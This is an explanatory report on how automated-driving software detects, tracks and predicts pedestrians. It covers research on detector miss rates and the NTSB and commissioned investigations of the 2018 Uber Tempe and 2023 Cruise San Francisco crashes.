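| Environmental occlusion | Partly behind a car, sign, plant or other object | 364 |
| Crowd occlusion | Partly behind other people | 438 |
| Ambiguous occlusion | Partly behind both | 130 |

Feifel and colleagues base the boundary between foreground and background on the distance a car needs to stop. For a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road, they add 12 metres of braking, 4 metres of travel while the software reacts, a 2-metre safety margin and the 4 metres from the rear axle to the front of the car, for a total of 22 metres. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall appears about 190 pixels tall.

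False positives can be divided into three types. A scale error is a box in the right place but of the wrong size, a localisation error is a box near a person but too far off to match, and a "ghost" is a box unrelated to any pedestrian. Only ghosts are likely to make a car brake for no reason, so a safety engineer can tolerate more of the other two types.

This sorting changed how the detectors ranked. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs. One design came first on both the standard score and a score for foreground pedestrians that counts only ghosts as false positives. But the designs that came second and last on the standard score swapped places on the foreground score. A developer choosing between those two by the standard score would have picked the one that missed more people close to the car.

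Feifel and colleagues also looked for a threshold at which each detector missed no foreground pedestrians. Seven of the 44 had no such threshold, even down to 0.01, though none of the seven missed more than 0.29%, or one person in 348. The thresholds that avoided misses also produced many ghosts. Even the design with the fewest produced 0.48 per image, or about five a second at ten images a second, which a tracker would have to filter out.

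The 22-metre boundary suits only slow traffic. At 50 km/h the same formula gives 45 metres, and many of the "background" pedestrians become urgent. The three occlusion groups also have no distance limit, so a child half hidden by a van 10 metres ahead is in the same group as someone half hidden 60 metres ahead. The foreground score leaves out that child, who is arguably the most important pedestrian in the image.

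### Hidden legs, posture and viewing angle

The images that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used are labeled with the positions of 17 body points on each pedestrian and whether each point is visible, so they could compare, for example, people with a visible left ankle to people with a hidden one. At a threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.5% of all pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, 12.2 points higher for a wrist, elbow or shoulder, and 4.7 points higher for an eye, ear or nose. A typical case of a hidden lower body is a person standing behind a parked car.

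The gap varied widely between detectors. When the left ankle was hidden, it was 6.4 points with Cascade R-CNN and 32.9 with YOLOv12-X, a larger version of the general-purpose detector. Cascade R-CNN's developers trained it on several large datasets before specialising it for pedestrian detection, which may explain much of the difference.

These figures do not isolate the effect of a single joint. The ankle figure largely measures the loss of the whole lower leg, because someone whose ankle is behind a car usually has a knee behind it too. The head figure is probably too low, because an eye also counts as hidden when a person faces away from the camera, and the detectors found people facing away more reliably than people facing towards it. Hiding the head behind a sign or a branch could affect detection much more than the 4.7-point figure suggests.

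The scoring rule may also inflate the figure for the lower body. Suppose the annotator's box covers the whole of a person behind a car, while the detector draws a box around the 45% that is visible. The IoU is then 0.45 at best, and the person counts as missed even though the detector has found them. General-purpose detectors seem the most likely to do this. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues gave YOLOv12-S further training on CityPersons, the gap for a hidden left ankle fell from 32.7 to 20.9 points, while the overall miss rate rose slightly, from 19.8% to 22.9%. That is what one would expect if the detector had learned to draw full-length boxes, although it might also have become better at recognising half-hidden people. (A short box is not harmless. Camera software that estimates distance from the point where a person's feet meet the road would place that person too far away.)

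Posture had a smaller effect. The detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people with their legs apart or bent, and people with straight elbows 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people seen from the front and 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. With almost 195,000 pedestrians, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues also calculated an effect size, Cohen's *h*. It averages 0.55 for a hidden left ankle but only 0.16 for leg position and 0.07 for side against front. The side view still matters because an approaching car usually sees a person crossing the road from the side. The direction of each gap stayed the same when they repeated the analysis with only people over 110 pixels tall, so distance does not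 explain it.

### Children, darkness and skin tone

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, labelled 20,115 pedestrians in four datasets as adults or children and ran eight detectors on them. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults, and all eight missed children significantly more often. Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already reported clearly worse results for children. According to Khoshkdahan and colleagues, the detectors in that audit missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, compared with 1.8 times in Li and colleagues' averages.

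The best detectors had the largest relative gaps between adults and children. A general-purpose version of Cascade R-CNN missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, a rate about five times as high. By contrast, Khoshkdahan and colleagues report that for posture and occlusion, detectors with fewer misses overall also tended to have smaller gaps between groups. Developers therefore can't assume that improving a detector's average performance solves the problem for children.

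Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often because of their size. The boxes drawn around children in the images are small, like those around the pedestrians that detectors miss. A child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres looks as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 31 metres, but the car has only 20 metres in which to stop. The explanation is plausible, but comparing box sizes does not show whether detectors would miss a child more often than an equally small adult figure. If they did, part of the cause might be the shortage of children in the data, since only 591 of the 20,115 labelled pedestrians were children.

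Darkness made things worse for everyone, but not equally for all detectors. Four of the eight are general-purpose and four specialise in pedestrians. Averaging Li and colleagues' results for each type gives these miss rates:

| Type of detector | Adults, day | Adults, night | Children, day | Children, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 8.1% | 12.7% | 33.3% | 46.1% |
| Pedestrian-specific | 29.5% | 62.7% | 49.2% | 80.3% |
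| All eight | 18.8% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 63.2% |

The overall average suggests that darkness doubles the miss rate for adults. Most of that increase comes from the specialised detectors. Their developers probably trained them mainly on daytime images, since CityPersons, a common training set for such detectors, contains no night images. The night results therefore reflect both the difficulty of seeing in the dark and a gap in the training data, which developers can fill. The published percentages also imply that the night result for children is based on only 71 children, so the miss rate of any one detector could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

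The detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate by day, about 17%. At night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors.

Studies disagree on whether detectors miss people with darker skin more often. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern as evidence that they do. Li and colleagues found that detectors missed people with lighter skin slightly more often, by an average of 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant. That average combines opposing results. Three general-purpose detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points, while three of the four specialised detectors missed people with darker skin more often, though not significantly.

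Li and colleagues took labels from the 2019 paper, so the two papers probably used some of the same American driving images. Their disagreement may therefore come from the choice of detectors and measures. The 2019 paper tested two general-purpose detectors, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues describe its result elsewhere as a 2.8% loss of precision in low light, a different measure from the miss rate. Li and colleagues' night images included only 119 people with darker skin, too few to rule out a modest gap. The evidence for an age gap is far stronger, because that gap appeared with every detector in every dataset.

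Recorded drives contain much less evidence about weather. Li and colleagues' annotators could judge the weather in 4,077 images, of which 277 showed rain. Li and colleagues left out fog and snow because they were so rare. Researchers who want a large sample of pedestrians in fog have to record one or add fog artificially, and a detector may perform differently in artificial fog than in real fog.

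All these detectors work from camera images. Lidar should narrow the gap between day and night, because Cui and colleagues' lidars recorded about as many points in the dark as in sunshine. But the researchers counted points on vehicles and bicycles, not pedestrian detections, so they did not measure how many people a combined camera and lidar system would miss at night. Lidar also helps less with detecting children, because a smaller body reflects fewer pulses.

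### Where the software loses a person

A miss rate for single images measures only detection, but the software can still lose a person in a later step. To find out at which step this happens, researchers need the software's intermediate results and recordings in which annotators have followed each person from frame to frame.

In *GateTrace*, He, Yu and Wong (2026) investigated why a system for counting people in stadium tunnels recorded 103 of 129 crossings by clearly visible people but only 40 of 138 by people who were mostly hidden. They used MOT20, a public set of crowd videos with labelled identities. They placed virtual lines across each scene, listed everyone who crossed them, and checked whether the software reported the same person crossing in the same direction at about the same time and place.

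They fixed their test procedure in advance for two of the videos. In these, three common trackers that shared one detector found 93% to 97% of crossings by people who were at least 75% visible, but only 19% to 33% of crossings by people who were less than 25% visible. Another tracker, BASE, which its developers had tuned on MOT20, found 78% of the low-visibility crossings. He and colleagues traced each of the missing ones to the point where it disappeared:

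| What happened to the missing crossing | ByteTrack | OC-SORT | BASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tracker output no nearby box that matched the person | 117 | 165 | 26 |
| There were boxes, but their track never crossed the line | 52 | 111 | 28 |
| The track crossed, but a check rejected it for not going far enough | 34 | 37 | 25 |
| The crossing did not count as that person's | 54 | 17 | 8 |
| Other reasons | 30 | 18 | 5 |
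| Total missed, out of 427 | 287 | 348 | 92 |

More than half of the losses in each column happened before a crossing reached the later checks, so relaxing those checks helped little. On the development videos, removing all of them raised BASE's low-visibility count from about 115 to 128 out of 180, but lowered the share of its reports that matched a real crossing on the reference list from about 96% to 77%.

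When He and colleagues gave one of the trackers the annotators' boxes instead of a detector's, it found 412 of the 427 crossings, so the tracker and the counting rules evidently work well with good input. In another test, they deleted half of each person's annotated positions. The software still found 89.6% of crossings when the deletions were scattered through the video, but only about 22% when the same number of positions were deleted in unbroken stretches. Part of that drop comes from a rule that erases a person's history after half a second without a position. For any tracker with a similar limit, a detector that misses a person for five frames in a row is more harmful than one that misses five scattered frames.

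The percentages do not carry over to cars. MOT20's cameras look down on dense crowds, while a car's cameras move and are close to the ground. A counter must also track each person's identity throughout a crossing, while a car can brake for a pedestrian without knowing whether it saw the same one two seconds earlier. BASE can use later frames, which a car does not have. A car developer can still copy the method of saving each intermediate result and finding the first one in which the person is missing.

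Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, traced errors through to the decision to stop. They placed imaginary robots in videos of pedestrians filmed by fixed, elevated cameras. Each robot had to stop whenever someone came within half a metre. They ran the stopping rule first on pedestrian positions marked by annotators and then on positions estimated by the camera software, so they could separate errors in the rule from errors in perception.

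In one scene, the robots failed to stop in 56.7% of dangerous moments, made up of 33.0% in which the software had no position for the person and 23.7% in which it had a wrong one. In the other scene, they failed in 77.5%, made up of 64.2% with no position and 13.3% with a wrong one. These rates are far too high to represent a car. Taiwo and Ekechi used a detector not trained for views from above, and it found only 43% and 26% of the annotated people. They also told the tracker which detection belonged to which person, which removed identity errors from the results.

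Their test of path prediction is more informative. When they extended each pedestrian's motion at constant velocity from the annotators' positions, the typical error after two seconds was 0.39 metres in one scene and 0.50 in the other. A Kalman filter using the camera software's positions was off by 1.46 and 2.06 metres. People in these scenes walked quite predictably, and most of the error came from inaccurate position measurements, so a better prediction model would have helped little. That may not be true at a kerb, where people stop and start, but the results suggest checking the measured positions before blaming the prediction.

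### Predicting whether someone will cross

Some developers train a separate network to judge whether a pedestrian is about to cross. In *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such networks on PIE and JAAD, two datasets recorded by cameras in moving cars. The networks based each prediction on up to 15 frames of observations. To imitate occlusion, the researchers deleted one to five of these frames, either scattered or in a row.

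With scattered frames deleted from PIE, the accuracy of an older network called PCPA fell from 83% with one frame missing to 70% with five. The accuracy of Liu and colleagues' network, which first reconstructs the missing frames, fell only from 91% to 90%. Their network was much more sensitive to small errors in the boxes. With five frames missing, random errors of about 5 pixels in the box positions, in images 1,920 pixels wide, reduced its accuracy from 90% to 79%, and errors of about 10 pixels reduced it to 71%. The 90% figure relies on boxes drawn by annotators, and a network using a real detector's boxes would probably do worse.

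Liu and colleagues describe two cases in which the network predicted that a pedestrian would cross, although the labels recorded no intention to do so. In one, the pedestrian stood still at a corner, but their bounding box grew and drifted across the image as the car approached. In the other, the pedestrian stepped forward as the car approached and then abruptly changed their behaviour. Errors like these would make a car brake unnecessarily. It is more dangerous to predict that someone will wait when they are about to step out. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so it does not show how common the more dangerous kind is.

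Even the longest simulated occlusion is milder than many real ones. When Liu and colleagues deleted five frames in a row instead of scattered ones, their network was still 89% correct on PIE, but it always had the other ten frames. If a parked van hides a pedestrian until just before they step into the road, the network has no earlier frames of that person to reconstruct the missing ones from.

### From a single image to a moving car

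The 44% miss rate for children is measured on single images. A car gets many images of each child it meets, so the share of children it fails to detect may be lower. The chance of missing the same child in ten images in a row is about 1 in 3,700 if the misses are independent, but still 44% if the detector misses the same children every time. Separate images can't show where the true figure lies between these two. To find it, researchers would need continuous recordings with every child labelled in every frame, and would have to report how long each child went undetected.

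The effect of a miss also depends on distance and speed. The car in the earlier braking example needs 28 metres to stop from 30 mph. If its detector misses a pedestrian 80 metres away, it has almost four seconds, or nearly 40 more images, to find them before it must start to react. If the detector first finds the pedestrian at 10 metres, the car hits them before the brakes take effect. At 60 mph the stopping distance is 86 metres, so a car that misses the pedestrian at 80 metres can no longer stop in time. A useful miss rate would therefore count the pedestrians the detector had not found by the time the car needed to brake. Calculating it would require the car's speed as well as the images.

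These detectors are public research models, not a driverless-taxi company's complete system. Several are years old, and each works from one camera image at a time. A company that trains on recordings from its own fleet and adds lidar and radar should miss far fewer people. Its system may still have the same weaknesses, since small bodies, hidden legs and a shortage of training examples make detection harder for any system that learns from images. Outsiders can't check this from the published research, but a company could run the same comparisons on its own recordings, and a regulator could ask for the results.

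## Investigations of the Tempe and San Francisco pedestrian crashes

Developers rarely publish what their software recorded before a car hit someone, but investigators obtained these records for two crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. The records from both cars included labels, tracks and predicted paths, so investigators could look for the step at which the software went wrong.

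### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of changing labels

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the fullest account of the Tempe crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame.

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with a roof lidar, eight radars and cameras around the vehicle. Shortly before 10 p.m., the SUV was driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lights. The only person inside was a safety driver, who sat at the wheel. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the central reservation, at a place with no crosswalk.

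The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was still about 107 metres away. The ADS then recorded the following:

| Time before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
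| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Three design rules produced these predictions. The ADS gave most types of object a "goal", so it generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal, treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the SUV's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the ADS stopped using the object's earlier positions.

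Each time the label changed, the ADS therefore treated Herzberg as a new object with no history, and usually as a stationary one. When a label lasted a little longer, the ADS combined her short history with the goal it assigned to a vehicle or bicycle, and predicted that she would travel along the next lane rather than cross the road.

The road measurements can be used to estimate roughly how far Herzberg moved during the tracking history that the ADS discarded. She was about 3 metres from the central kerb when the radar first detected her, and the middle of the SUV's lane was about 12 metres from the kerb. She walked the 9 metres or so between them in 5.6 seconds, an average of 1.6 metres per second. By 2.5 seconds before impact, the lidar had been detecting her for 2.7 seconds, during which she would have walked more than 4 metres towards the SUV's lane. If the ADS had kept those positions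 and assumed that she would keep walking, it would have predicted that she would be in front of the SUV.

### People crossing away from a crosswalk

The NTSB's wording on the Tempe crash is less clear than the common press version, in which Uber's software could not recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

According to the NTSB's description of the design, the ADS did not assign a goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians. This implies that the ADS could apply that label away from crosswalks.

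In its account of the crash, however, the NTSB writes that the ADS never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This supports the press version. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, has a similar sentence but adds that the ADS failed to predict her goal "as a jaywalking pedestrian or a cyclist".

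The description of the design is probably more reliable because it is more specific and fits the repair Uber made afterwards, which allowed the ADS to predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. On this reading, Uber had left mid-block crossings out of its path prediction, and the wrong labels were a separate failure. The NTSB does not explain in either document why the software assigned those labels. The bicycle at Herzberg's side may have contributed to the errors, but the investigators report no test of this.

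Uber expected its cars to encounter people crossing mid-block. Its safety drivers told investigators that this happened routinely, and Uber used motorised dummies on a closed track to train drivers for it.

### Why the car did not brake

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the ADS predicted for the first time that Herzberg would be fully in the SUV's path. At 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, she was about 23 metres away. (The true figure is slightly lower, because the SUV was already slowing for a planned turn.) Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. Even if the brakes had reached that limit instantly, the SUV would have needed

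*v² / (2a) = 19.2² / (2 × 7) = 26 metres*

to stop. It would have reached the point of impact at about 15 mph.

The brakes could not reach the limit instantly, because Uber had also limited the jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 metres per second cubed. Building up to full braking therefore took 7/5 = 1.4 seconds. In that time the SUV would travel

*19.2 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 = 24.6 metres*

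and still be doing 32 mph. It would need another 14.7 metres to stop, 39 metres in all. It would have reached Herzberg before the brakes reached full strength.

The ADS suppressed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required more than the permitted braking or jerk. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the safety driver had a chance to take over. When the second ended, the SUV was 0.2 seconds from Herzberg. Permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the ADS to brake hard only to make a collision less severe. The ADS sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown, but the SUV hit her at 39 mph.

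The table compares the effects of these limits, starting from 43 mph and 23 metres away:

| Braking rule | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² at once | 20 m | Stops in time |
| 7 m/s² at once | 26 m | 15 mph |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 30 m | 22 mph |
| 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 39 m | 34 mph |
| The same after a one-second delay | 59 m | 43 mph |

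The first row uses the deceleration Tempe police calculated for the SUV on that road, 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity. At that rate, a stop was barely physically possible, though real brakes take a moment to respond. The speed in the last row is higher than the actual impact speed because it leaves out the slowing for the turn.

The table also leaves out Herzberg's movement, so it understates how much braking could have helped. If the SUV had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have arrived about 0.6 seconds later than it did, and she would have walked almost another metre, which might have been enough for her to get clear.

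The late prediction did more harm than the suppression. From 45 mph, the SUV needed about 42 metres to stop within both of Uber's braking limits, and 2.5 seconds before impact it was roughly 48 metres from the point of collision. If the ADS had predicted at that moment that she would cross, it could have stopped the SUV with normal braking, and the suppression would never have begun.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the SUV brake or swerve violently. Waiting a second makes some sense if an attentive person is ready to brake, but the ADS did not alert the safety driver when the suppression began.

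The driver's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up only about 1 second before it. Over the whole trip, she was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the SUV was moving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

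An attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that visibility was much better than the dashcam video suggests, in which she appears only about 2 seconds before impact. In a police test, an officer driving the SUV slowly could see a colleague in dark clothes from 194 metres away.

The SUV also had Volvo's own AEB, which switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing with its AEB on. The simulated SUV avoided her in 17, mostly by slowing enough for her to pass, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulations assumed perfect sensors.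 The AEB's pedestrian function also worked only up to 43 mph, almost exactly the SUV's speed when the AEB would have braked.

### Uber's changes and its resimulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, its ADS kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. Uber had removed the one-second suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed and allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe. It had also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's AEB could stay on, and it put a second person back in each car. The NTSB urged regulators to vet such tests before approving them.

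The new braking rules alone would not have stopped the SUV in time if the ADS had still predicted the collision only 1.2 seconds ahead. As the third row of the table shows, the SUV would have reached Herzberg's position at about 22 mph, assuming Uber kept its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared.

Uber then ran a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber concluded that the new version would have prevented the crash.

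That is plausible, but it is Uber's own claim, and its engineers knew the details of the crash before they ran the test. The new software also included several changes, so the result does not show how much each one helped. Either keeping the track history or improving the labels might have been enough on its own. Running the old software with one change at a time would have separated these effects.

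The test also covers only missed hazards, and reducing those can increase false alarms. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. That is weak evidence about how often the new software would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph.

### San Francisco: a pedestrian tracked for 38 seconds

Cruise commissioned two reports on its crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car. Cruise (2024) filed both with the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of Exponent's analysis redacted. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and interpreted them more critically. He had no data of his own, so he could not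 independently confirm the evidence.

The Cruise car, with no one inside, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman stepped into it against the pedestrian signal.

| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 38.3 s before | The Cruise car detects the woman, labels her correctly and begins tracking her |
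| 7.9 s before | She steps into the crosswalk |
| 5.3 s before | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; the car is doing about 13.5 mph and accelerating |
| 4.7 s before | She stops in the next lane, in front of the Nissan |
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph |
| 2.0 s before | The Cruise car loses its continuous track of her |
| 0.78 s before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
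| 0.25 s before | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 s after | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off again |
| 8.8 s after | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The Cruise car's perception worked well until the Nissan hit the woman. From 4.8 seconds before the second impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the ADS compared each path only with the Cruise car's route. It did not check whether the Nissan might hit her, or whether she might then end up in the Cruise car's lane.

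The Nissan hit the pedestrian and carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds. Within about a second of that first collision, the Cruise car's tracking of her became intermittent, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her. It finally braked because it detected something in the space ahead. Koopman describes this tracking failure as "forgetting" a pedestrian, and argues that no car should lose track of someone who has just been hit a few feet away.

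### Whether the Cruise car could have avoided her

In a blog post that accompanied the reports, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. Exponent concludes only that the collision "may not have been avoidable". Koopman argues that the car had enough time to avoid her.

All three positions concern Exponent's calculation that the car could have avoided contact completely if its software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. The pedestrian landed in the car's lane at that same moment. A car that waited for her to land would have needed to react instantly, so Koopman's claim is physically correct but sets a standard that no real system can meet.

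A faster reaction would still have made the impact much slower. The Cruise car's software took 0.53 seconds to command braking, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph. Autoware's detection pipeline took 128 milliseconds in *ADPerf*. If the Cruise car had requested braking that soon after she landed, it would have been about 1 metre short of the distance it needed to stop, and would have hit her at about 9 mph, assuming a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. Exponent agrees that earlier braking might have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much.

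The Cruise car could also have reacted to the first collision. Exponent suggests that even this might not have prevented the second, but that is hard to reconcile with its own figures. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and a request for full braking would have been early enough until 0.78 seconds before the second impact. The Cruise car therefore had about 2.1 seconds after the first collision to make that request. Exponent may have had other reasons in the parts that Cruise blacked out, but the published figures support Koopman's view on this point.

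Exponent's comparison with human drivers is sounder. The firm estimates that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking from this speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The total exceeds the 2.9 seconds available, so a typical driver would probably have hit her too. But the comparison does not show what a computer could do, and Koopman objects that Exponent applies inconsistent standards, crediting the car with precise predictions when it accelerates towards a pedestrian but excusing its slow reaction by pointing to human limits.

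Koopman also criticises that acceleration. The Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She was, but the higher speed left less time to deal with surprises. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with a California law on drivers approaching a crosswalk. The law requires them to slow down "or take any other action" necessary to protect the pedestrian, so a breach is less certain than he suggests, though his safety argument does not depend on one.

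According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car "braked aggressively" but still hit the pedestrian. Exponent's data show that it had slowed by only about 0.5 mph, from 19.1 to 18.6, when it hit her, and most of the braking came afterwards.

### Why the car moved again

Cruise had designed its ADS to stop and stay where it was after a serious frontal impact, and to pull over after a less serious one to avoid blocking traffic. To choose between these responses, the ADS had to work out which part of the car had been hit, which it did partly from the object's track just before impact.

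That track was wrong because the woman was lying too close to the front of the car for its lidars to detect most of her body. Only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view. The ADS placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over, although the front left wheel had already run over her.

The ADS would have made the same choice if it had labelled her correctly throughout, because it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian when it assessed a collision. According to Exponent, the root cause of the second movement was that the ADS mistook the collision for a side impact, and the inaccurate track contributed to that mistake.

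The car kept driving partly because of a map error. It was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane. The ADS therefore did not classify the car's position as a stopping place, and the car reached 7.7 mph.

The car's left-side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The automated driving system (ADS) briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The ADS stopped the car only because it registered a difference in speed between one wheel and the others as a fault in the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

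Koopman argues that the car should have waited for a person to assess the scene. Cruise's remote operators connected to the car within about 5 seconds of the impact, but it had started moving again in less than 2 seconds. A short wait would have blocked the lane slightly longer. Koopman suspects that earlier complaints about stranded Cruise cars had encouraged the company to clear the road quickly, although neither report establishes this.

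In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems (NHTSA recall 23E086). The update changed how the automated driving system assesses collisions. Cruise stated that a car with the new software would have stayed stopped after hitting the pedestrian, but did not claim that it would have avoided hitting her. The recall report does not describe a fix for the tracking failure or the late braking.

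Cruise showed journalists a video of the San Francisco crash that ended before its car hit the pedestrian, and Koopman notes that the company's first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention that the car dragged her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards them. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was complete. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

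### Detected, then misread

Both cars detected the pedestrian before the crash. Uber's automated driving system had detections of Herzberg for 5.6 seconds, and Cruise's tracked the woman in San Francisco for more than half a minute. Both cars might have passed a test that checked only whether they could detect a pedestrian ahead.

Both systems lost information they had already collected. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's tracking history under a written rule while she was walking normally and in clear view. Cruise's software lost track of the woman during a violent and unusual movement, and the car's body then hid most of her from the lidars. Uber could fix its main fault by changing the rule. Cruise could make its car stay still after a collision, but building a tracker that can follow someone thrown over a moving car is much harder.

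In Tempe, the ADS used object labels to predict Herzberg's path, so a better pedestrian classifier would have addressed part, but not all, of the problem. It would have addressed almost none of the problem in San Francisco, where the car's actions after the impact depended on the woman's position and even a perfect label would not have prevented the dragging.

### What a single crash can prove

One well-recorded crash is enough to prove that a particular failure can happen. In Tempe, the records show the system's changing labels for the pedestrian, the design description contains the rule that discarded her tracking history, and the predicted paths match what that rule would produce. The evidence on Cruise is weaker because outsiders cannot check the parts the company blacked out. Still, the recorded movement and the car's misidentification of the collision type leave little doubt about why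 it pulled forward.

One crash cannot show how much each contributing factor mattered. Herzberg might have survived if the ADS had kept her tracking history, if Volvo's AEB had been on, or if the safety driver had been watching the road. Any one of these could have been enough to save her, so it isn't meaningful to assign each factor a percentage of the crash.

The NTSB's findings also cannot show how often the failure occurs. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. They had presumably given other pedestrians changing labels too, and passed them safely because those pedestrians were not on a collision course. The NTSB does not report how many such encounters there were, so the fault might have led to a dangerous prediction in one out of 100 or one out of 100,000.

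In its recall report, Cruise calculated that this fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles before the crash. If such crashes occur at random, one in 5 million miles gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million. That range probably overstates the risk, because people calculate such ranges only after a crash and not for the many fleets that have had none. Cruise based its narrower estimate on reviews of past drives and on simulations, so the estimate depends on how realistically the simulations represented a person lying in front of the car.

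## Recalls, federal inquiries and incident reports

Some faults are so rare that they appear only after a company has a large fleet on the road. Waymo's cars had driven themselves more than 170 million miles by June 2026, according to a company figure reported in The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). A fault that caused serious collisions at the rate Cruise estimated after its San Francisco crash would cause about 2 to 17 of them over that distance. The public learns of such faults mostly from recall reports, which the companies write, and from federal inquiries, which can stay open for more than a year.

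### What a recall report contains

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must send NHTSA a "Part 573" report, named after the federal regulation that requires it. The company describes the defect, its risks, its cause and the remedy, states how many vehicles may have it, and includes a dated list of events. NHTSA publishes the report and acknowledges it in a letter that restates the problem. In NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), for example, the agency asks Zoox to check the details and reminds it to send eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones, but does not assess whether Zoox's account is correct.

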